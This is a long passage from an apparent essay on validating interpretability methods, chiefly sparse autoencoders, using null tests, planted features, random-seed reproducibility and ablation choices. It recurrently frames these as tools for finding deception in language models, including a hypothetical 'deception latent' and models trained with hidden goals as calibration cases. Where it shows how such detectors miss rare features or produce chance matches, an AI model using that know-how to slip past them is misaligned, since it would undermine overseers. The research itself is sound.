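Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, answered Collins by pointing to calibration, which means testing an instrument on something known first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of a physicist who checks that a new spectrometer shows the Balmer series, a familiar set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, before trusting it on an unknown substance. Weber's critics similarly put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, whereas Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, even when his critics applied it. The entry also reports that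 Weber once found coincidences between two detectors in data taken four hours apart. Franklin co-wrote the entry, so this is one side's account, but it is a strong case against Weber.

Collins replied that the critics' electrostatic pulse differed from a gravitational wave because it was applied to one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it. In a passage Feiten quotes, Collins says calibration assumes "near identity of effect between the surrogate signal and the unknown signal". Weber could have resisted his critics longer by denying this assumption. Franklin answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the match is clear in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish it when it isn't. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, adds that such assumptions are tentative and later results can correct them.

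Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's, because when Weber suggested that real waves came in longer pulses than expected, his critics searched for long pulses too. But Collins's point remains a problem in a field where nobody knows how the test case differs from the real one.

### Planting features

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from features they chose, much as a detector can be tested with a pulse of known energy. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction, and each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 latents, with a target of 20 active at a time. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the nearest latent. This similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at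 right angles.

In the easier of two versions, all the features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation and sets the others to zero, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, control sparsity less rigidly and recovered almost none. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet the three designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. TopK's success shows that the task was possible.

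In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth, TopK, accounted for about as much and recovered 43 per cent. All four mainly found the most common features. This skew helps to explain how an autoencoder can score well and still miss most features, since the most common 8 per cent account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations. Every design missed the rare features, and a feature for deception might well be rare.

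Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, got a different result when they planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension instead of 32. With enough latents and the right sparsity penalty, a standard autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real language model.

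Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artifact of their artificial data, because on real activations TopK is no better than the other designs at outscoring partly random autoencoders. The evidence for this suspicion is thin. TopK also did best on another artificial benchmark, which includes correlated features, with an average similarity of 0.64 against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs at the same sparsity setting. Scores on real activations can't show how many features TopK recovered, because nobody has a list of the features in those activations.

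Researchers build the data for all these tests as sums of a few overlapping directions, so an autoencoder's success on them is no evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

### When there is nothing to find

In a null test, someone runs a method on a case with nothing of the relevant kind to find. Weber in effect ran one by accident when he found coincidences in data taken four hours apart. No wave could have produced those coincidences, so they came from something in the noise or the analysis.

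The poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the most famous deliberate null test. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a brain with no activity will produce about 130 false alarms. The remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test when there are many tests. Bennett told Live Science (*Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*) that the poster was for the minority of researchers who didn't do this.

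The largest dictionaries in the study by Korznikov and colleagues have 131,072 latents, about as many as a scan has voxels. Suppose a developer uses 50 replies to search one of these dictionaries for a latent that distinguishes deceptive replies from honest ones. A latent that classified replies at random would have about a 1 in 84,000 chance of getting at least 40 right, so the search should turn up one or two latents that are at least 80 per cent accurate by luck.

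Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a version of the salmon test on a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that matched whether the review was positive. They found several simple correlations, of the sort that a correction for the number of tests would remove. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, because a random network still receives the words, and "wonderful" and "awful" produce different activations in it. Beating chance is therefore too easy a standard for a probe. A comparison with a random network, like the one in the first Othello study, is stricter. Méloux and colleagues report that this comparison eliminates some findings from probes and makes others much smaller.

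They argue more generally that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate. Anyone who offers one has chosen, knowingly or not, which questions about the network it should answer, which forms of explanation to allow and how to measure mistakes. An explanation *e* then has an average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q, S_e(q))\big]$$

where *q* is the network's true answer to a question, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives and *D* is the size of the mistake. For a probe that gets 40 of 50 replies right, the estimated error is 0.2. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the uncertainty of such a figure and test it against stated alternatives, such as "the probe is reading individual words". They exempt exploratory work that is meant only to produce hypotheses. They also acknowledge that a null test can't choose between two explanations that fit the network equally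 well, which they consider the deeper problem.

As they point out, many of the improvements in the field's methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This counts against the objection that the field needs better methods more than statistics.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues applied a null test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions:

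- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

Another language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a description, a model used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage showed where the latent was active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

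In the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings stayed near chance. The random networks did relatively worse at the smallest model size. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of trained and random networks with broadly similar accuracy.

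The model with noisy embeddings had all its trained weights and failed, and the untrained model had learned nothing and did well. What the untrained model did have was a fixed vector for each token. Random weights scramble that vector, but they scramble it in the same way every time. Most words are also rare, so any passage contains only a few of the many possible ones. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists which few items are present and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

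$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the list *z* is as sparse as before, and an autoencoder can find the new directions as easily as the old ones. Transformers also include nonlinear steps. In small experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step seemed both to preserve this sparse structure and to add sparsity, and Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more.

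One latent from the largest model before training was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A person could easily describe this latent, but it detects the word regardless of its meaning, and the network didn't need to learn anything to represent that.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure on which the networks differed. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent is active on only one token and 2 bits if it is equally active on four. Entropy rose towards the later layers in trained models and tended to be lower in random ones. Latents from the model with noisy embeddings also had high entropy, but their descriptions were poor, so high entropy alone doesn't distinguish trained models. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

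The result may also be particular to language. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the data the way a word's meaning is.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of their autoencoders rather than the network itself. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the rebuilt activations. The researchers trained some autoencoders with a fixed random encoder and others with a fixed random decoder. In a third baseline, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

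They tested all of these on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One test picks the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. Another copies latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. For BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma, the results were:

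| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Accuracy of one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline results, including the 0.87 against 0.90 for automated labels, compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test. The best baseline was the random decoder for accuracy (0.69 against the autoencoder's 0.72) and the soft-frozen decoder for editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline matched these scores on every test.

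"Random" needs care here, because a label describes when a latent is active. That depends on the encoder, which trains freely in both baselines with a restricted decoder. The random encoder is a fairer null test for labels, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. The limit of 37 degrees is also fairly loose. A direction can stay within it and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to its random start. But this freedom doesn't explain most of the result. When the researchers cut the limit to about 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the accuracy to 0.64.

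Although the results are described as a "match", the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for accuracy and 20 of 30 for editing, across both models and three training runs. With only three runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

The results still undermine the scores. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a random decoder with an accuracy of 0.69 keeps almost nine tenths of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the dictionary is so large that some of its tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by chance. The salmon result also came from chance matches among many comparisons.

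The editing results are weaker evidence outside this one layer. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. These similar scores mostly show that the edits hardly worked with any autoencoder.

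### Do the tests discredit the features?

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that these experiments discredit the scores but not the features. Both teams agree. Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs", and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. The reply is sound. If a medical test comes back positive for nine in ten sick people and almost as large a share of healthy people, a positive result is almost no evidence of illness, but it doesn't show that the patient is well either.

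Even if this reply is right, a good label score alone gives almost no support to the claim that a latent represents something the network learned. The claim is better supported for latents with evidence that doesn't depend on average label scores. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, got the answer "Sacramento" by swapping one group of latents for another.

The reply also doesn't apply to the test with planted features, because the autoencoders themselves failed it. A defender would have to argue that real activations are easier to decompose than the artificial ones. That may be true, but Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations among real features to make the task harder.

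Some of what an autoencoder finds in a random network may still be true. Heap and colleagues point out that such a network carries out a simple computation, passing on the structure of its input, and an autoencoder may describe this correctly. The latent for "trainers" supports a claim of presence, but not a claim that the network learned a concept. Whether a null test undermines a finding therefore depends on what researchers claim the finding shows.

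### Designing a null test

Suppose a developer reports that a latent represents deception because it separates deceptive replies from honest ones with 80 per cent accuracy. The first step is to list the ways the latent could reach that accuracy if the claim were false. The developer may have found the latent by luck, the deceptive replies may use different words from the honest ones, or the autoencoder may produce such latents whatever the network has learned. Testing each possibility requires randomising something different. Most of the options below come from Méloux and colleagues, who recommend several of them.

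| What to randomise | What stays the same | What an equally good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The labels "deceptive" and "honest" | Model, text and activations | The search can find a match for any labels |
| All the model's weights | Text and architecture | The model's training isn't needed |
| All weights except the embeddings | Text, architecture and word vectors | The word vectors are enough |
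| The weights of one block | The rest of the model | What that block learned isn't needed |
| The axes of activation space, by rotating them | Distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons have no special role |
| The autoencoder's encoder or decoder | Model and activations | What that part learned isn't needed |

Randomising a network's weights should change what the network has learned and keep everything else as close to the original as possible. A careless randomisation can also change the scale of the activations, which makes the null test too easy to pass. Heap and colleagues gave their random weights the same average and spread as the trained ones, and the results were closer to the trained model's than those from the untrained Pythia weights were.

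The randomisation must also be able to change the score. Rotating the axes is a good test of a claim about individual neurons, but it is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match and give the same accuracy.

The developer should then repeat the whole analysis on the randomised version, including the search. If she picked the best of 131,072 latents, she has to shuffle the labels, pick the best latent again and compare the two winners. Comparing her latent with one random latent would ignore the luck involved in searching. If *k* of *B* randomised runs score at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a score under the null hypothesis is at most about

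$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Twenty runs are enough for a *p* value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. Shuffling labels takes little extra compute because the developer can reuse the recorded activations. Because a reliable difference can still be tiny, she should also report the gap between the real and shuffled scores, as researchers do when they report a probe's selectivity.

A method that never finds anything will pass every null test, so a developer who reports finding no deception needs a calibration case too. Researchers can plant features in artificial data or train a model to have a hidden goal, then check whether the method finds what they planted. The planted case should be about as rare and subtle as the real one might be, because an autoencoder that finds a feature active in one sample in 20 may miss one active in one in 100,000.

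## Repeating the measurement with a new random seed

Researchers don't know which features an autoencoder should find in a real network, but they can train it twice and compare the results. A number called the random seed determines the random directions that fill the autoencoder's dictionary before training. The second run uses a new seed but the same network, text and settings. Repeating the measurement this way takes the least work because it needs no labels, planted features or second method.

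If the two dictionaries differ, the network can't be the reason, because it hasn't changed. A latent that appears in only one of them depends partly on the random seed. If the dictionaries agree, chance is an unlikely explanation, but anything else the two runs share could still explain the agreement. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between runs a "pre-requisite" for recovering a network's true features, which is a weaker claim than calling it proof.

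### Counting the latents that two runs share

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary has no special connection to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a standard algorithm that pairs each latent with exactly one latent in the other dictionary and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is much smaller than chance would typically give, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

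In a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds. In a dictionary a quarter of that size, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

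Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the second dictionary was only 0.10. A developer who searches one dictionary for a deception latent and finds none may therefore have missed one that another seed would have produced. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of containing such a latent, a single run will miss it 70 per cent of the time, and five independent runs will all miss it 17 per cent of the time.

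Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and not a complete list of the features a model uses. They also found that autoencoders with a penalty on the latents' strengths, like the version Cunningham and colleagues used, agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Agreement fell as dictionaries got larger and rose with longer training.

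### How often a latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each individual latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then picked one autoencoder as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the *N* = 95 others. The estimated reappearance probability of latent *i* is

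$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

where $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder direction in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent *j* in run *k*. The term in the sum is 1 if run *k* contains a close enough direction and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the directions closest to a latent in the first five runs have similarities of 0.93, 0.88, 0.41, 0.74 and 0.69. Three reach 0.7, so the estimate so far is 3/5 = 0.6. If 76 of all 95 runs reach 0.7, the final estimate is 76/95 = 0.80. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 95), or about 0.04, so the true probability is likely between 0.72 and 0.88. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four runs or fewer).

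The mean was about 0.75. Many latents came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The proportions varied with the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variation explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
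| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

With about 60 active latents per token, the penalised design is far more stable than TopK but rebuilds the activations less accurately. Lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the greater stability, because the penalised design still has far fewer unstable latents when accuracy is nearly the same, as in the second and third rows. However, it needs almost three times as many active latents per token to reach that accuracy.

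To find out which latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents did much more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. The two groups also respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of the automated descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32 per cent of those of stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and one stable latent responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

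### Why 30 per cent and 0.75 can both be right

The mean reappearance probability is also the share of latents that a second run matches on average. If four latents have probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75, and each additional run contains three of the four. A second run therefore matches, on average, 75 per cent of the latents for GPT-2 and 30 per cent for Llama.

The two teams studied different networks, and one team's dictionary was eight times as large as the other's. Paulo and Belrose also required both the encoder and decoder directions to match, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Both teams found that requiring one-to-one pairing made little difference. Requiring the encoder to match as well, however, can greatly reduce the share of latents that match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek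 and Crook (2026) trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48 per cent of latents had a match by decoder direction alone, but fewer than 2 per cent did when the encoder direction also had to match. It isn't clear how much of the gap between 30 and 75 per cent comes from the matching rule and how much from the network and the dictionary.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want consistency across runs to become a standard test, and report a more encouraging 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language models. But 0.80 is the average similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that match. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69, but no pair would count as a match at the usual threshold. Reproducibility figures should therefore be reported with the matching rule used.

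### A plane without fixed axes

A latent that fails to reappear might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of activation space.

Two runs can recover the same plane but different directions within it. Suppose the first run yields three arrows of equal length from the centre of a sheet of paper, pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and the second yields arrows of the same length pointing to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. Each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them has a match. But either set can reach every point on the sheet by adding positive multiples of its arrows. For example, the first run's 12 o'clock arrow is the sum of the second run's arrows at 10 and 2 o'clock.

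Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this situation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 features in many different directions and 20 more in a single plane. Almost every run recovered latents for the 80. Latents for the other 20 were recovered only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance. In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable latents described other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as its own.

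The result for GPT-2 is less striking than the artificial one. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Even 460 dimensions chosen at random would capture 60 per cent of a vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism for instability but do not prove that it explains every unstable latent.

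Song and colleagues give conditions under which two runs must produce the same dictionary. Two of these conditions are that the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and that no two different combinations of a few latents add up to the same activation. Real autoencoders don't meet the first, and the second fails when three latents lie in one plane. Song and colleagues' theory favours TopK, which also did better than the penalised design on their artificial data. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking on real language models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

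When a new seed changes a latent's direction within a plane but not the plane itself, the plane is a better unit of analysis than any single direction. If a researcher called one such direction the network's "sarcasm feature", another seed would have given her a different direction and perhaps a different name. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) cites growing evidence that many concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces. If a network stored the time of day as a position on a circle, no direction in the circle's plane would be special. An autoencoder could represent the circle with a small group of latents that together span the plane, or with many latents that each cover a few hours.

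Other latents do seem to be more than arbitrary directions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked when the stable latents of a small Pythia model were active. The activations of a latent and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-closest direction. If a match were merely some nearby direction in a shared plane, the two correlations should not differ so sharply. The number of stable latents depends heavily on the settings. With 64 active latents per token, 64 per cent of the dictionary was stable across three seeds, but with 256 only 3.4 per cent was, partly because most latents were never active.

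Lim and colleagues could also predict stability from a single run. Using six simple statistics, they ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours'. To the researchers' surprise, latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. A developer who can't run many repeats could use this prediction to decide which latents to distrust.

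### When the most important latents don't recur

Stable latents matter more on average, but most of the latents that seem most important can be unstable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In GPT-2 and four other models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run.

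These models have a few enormous activations, which put nearly all the variation along one direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (12, 0). One latent along (1, 0) with strength 12 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with strength 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run may learn a different pair. Removing the (0.6, 0.8) latent leaves (6, −8), whose second coordinate should be 0. The resulting damage makes the removed latent look vital, although most of the damage occurs because the second coordinates no longer cancel.

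TopK training favours neither solution, but a penalty on strengths favours the first, because its strengths add up to 12 rather than 20. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy or sparsity. Most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction, but different runs now learned the same ones. Removing that direction before training also raised the share, to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. The network was the same throughout, so whether its apparently most important latents recurred depended on how the autoencoder was trained.

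### More data and smaller weights

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens for the language model Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but in one of them only 2.2 per cent of the latents met the strict matching rule. With 50 million tokens, the figure was 28.9 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction long before its individual latents have stabilised. The study varied the amount of data and not the seed, so it can't show how well two runs on all 500 million tokens would agree.

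More data doesn't seem to remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs will converge on the same latents as the data grows, if training succeeds and only one dictionary is best. If several dictionaries are equally good, as with the arrows on the sheet, different runs may still learn different ones even with more data.

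Jedryszek and Crook tried to stabilise TopK autoencoders by penalising large weights. On a small Pythia model, the share of live latents that met the strict rule across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the version they studied most closely. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Still, the number of latents that met the rule rose from fewer than 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699), so the penalty did more than remove latents that failed to recur.

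They also report that adding a latent's direction to the model's activations steered its text towards the expected concept in 13.0 per cent of attempts, up from 6.3 per cent. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder because they had no valid description. If those were counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0 per cent, only slightly above 6.3 per cent.

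### Repeatable artifacts

Repeating a measurement with a new seed tests only whether the result depends on what the seed changes. If an autoencoder's penalty on strengths leads it to merge "red" and "triangle" into one latent, it will tend to do so whatever the seed. The latent would have a reappearance probability near 1 and still be an artifact of the penalty. Similarly, two mercury thermometers of the same design will agree with each other even if mercury expands unevenly. Agreement between different kinds of method can therefore be stronger evidence.

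Archetypal autoencoders, for example, are designed to learn stable dictionaries, so they build every direction as a mixture of fixed candidate points, usually the centres of clusters in the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their stability to how researchers initialise and score them. Runs can end up with similar dictionaries because they start from the same points, so the similarity alone doesn't show that they found the same thing.

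Even ordinary seed studies leave a lot unchanged between runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues warn probably makes latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and some of the agreement they found probably came from the shared seed.

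Reappearance is still informative, and unlike label scores, it clearly distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one. But two latents with matching directions may not have the same function. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from an image network and, separately, the matching latent found in another run. The pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the network's output was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches. Two latents can add the same direction to the activations but be active on different parts of an image.

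## Checking what an intervention shows

Li removed latents with matching directions one at a time, compared the damage, and found that such latents can differ in function. Many researchers trust such experiments more than any reading of activations, and the philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known argument for doing so. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he recalled a friend's search for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge. The experimenters suspended a tiny ball of niobium and changed its charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He also argued that biologists learn to trust a microscope partly by injecting or pricking a cell and watching the expected change appear.

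Hacking's argument requires more than a successful manipulation. The physicists already knew what electrons would do to the ball, and they used that knowledge to investigate something else. A researcher who changes 12 activations in a language model knows which numbers she changed, but usually not what they represent. If the model's answer changes too, she has good evidence that those activations affect the answer, but she still has to find out why.

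### Choosing a replacement value

Nobody can simply take an activation out of a network, because the next layer has to receive some number. Researchers therefore replace it, and each kind of replacement carries its own assumption:

| Intervention | Replacement value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | At zero, the component contributes nothing |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of reference inputs | The average is neutral |
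| Resampling ablation | The component's value on a different input | The other input lacks the information in question and adds nothing else that matters |
| Activation patching | The component's value on a chosen source input | The two inputs differ only in the property under study |

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 2.4 and 2.6. Setting it to zero moves it far outside its normal range, and later layers may depend on it staying near 2.5 whatever the question is. Replacing an activation with its mean can cause the same problem. If a neuron is at +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, its mean is 0, a value it never takes.

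Barez and colleagues give formulas for two properties that researchers want to establish with these interventions. Let *M* be a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer. For a set of components *S*,

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M \text{ in the normal model}\big]}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M \text{ with everything except } S \text{ replaced}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M \text{ in the normal model}\big]}$$

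If *M* is normally 4 and falls to 1 when a researcher replaces *S*, the necessity score is 0.75. If *M* is 3 when she replaces everything except *S*, the sufficiency score is also 0.75.

A component's necessity and sufficiency scores can be completely different. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because the other still produces the behaviour when one is removed. A low necessity score is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. If the behaviour needs both components, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They also recommend measuring specificity, the share of a component's total effect that falls on the behaviour in question and not on a set of control behaviours. Necessity doesn't measure this,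 because a component that the model needs to produce any coherent text is necessary for the behaviour without explaining it in particular.

### Twelve neurons that don't represent Paris

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that an intervention's result can depend heavily on the replacement value. The experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capitals with two options each, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the wrong one. Yavuz chose 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero, and changed them only at the last token of the prompt.

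There is more evidence for the role of these 12 neurons than for many published findings about circuits. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. The same neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

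Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1 per cent at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Mean ablation had just as little effect. Both changes were small because these neurons hardly vary. Their activations typically had a magnitude of about 2.5, and on a given question they typically differed from the average for the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carries information about Paris or any other particular answer.

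The 27 per cent result still shows that the neurons have an effect. But calling the group a "capital city circuit" would have been a mistake, and the usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed it, because random neurons differ from the chosen ones in importance as well as content. Giving the same neurons values from other questions tests only the content.

### From Scar to Simba

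Yavuz's second study responds to a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on clean neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When the Goodfire team removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The published account omits how the team chose the number of neurons, what replaced the activations and whether fewer would have been enough.

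Yavuz wrote 20 questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" A model has to identify Simba, the "bridge", and then his father's killer, Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights could recall nearly all the separate facts but combined them correctly for only about half of the questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered correctly by a clear enough margin. For each of these, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") into the two-step question.

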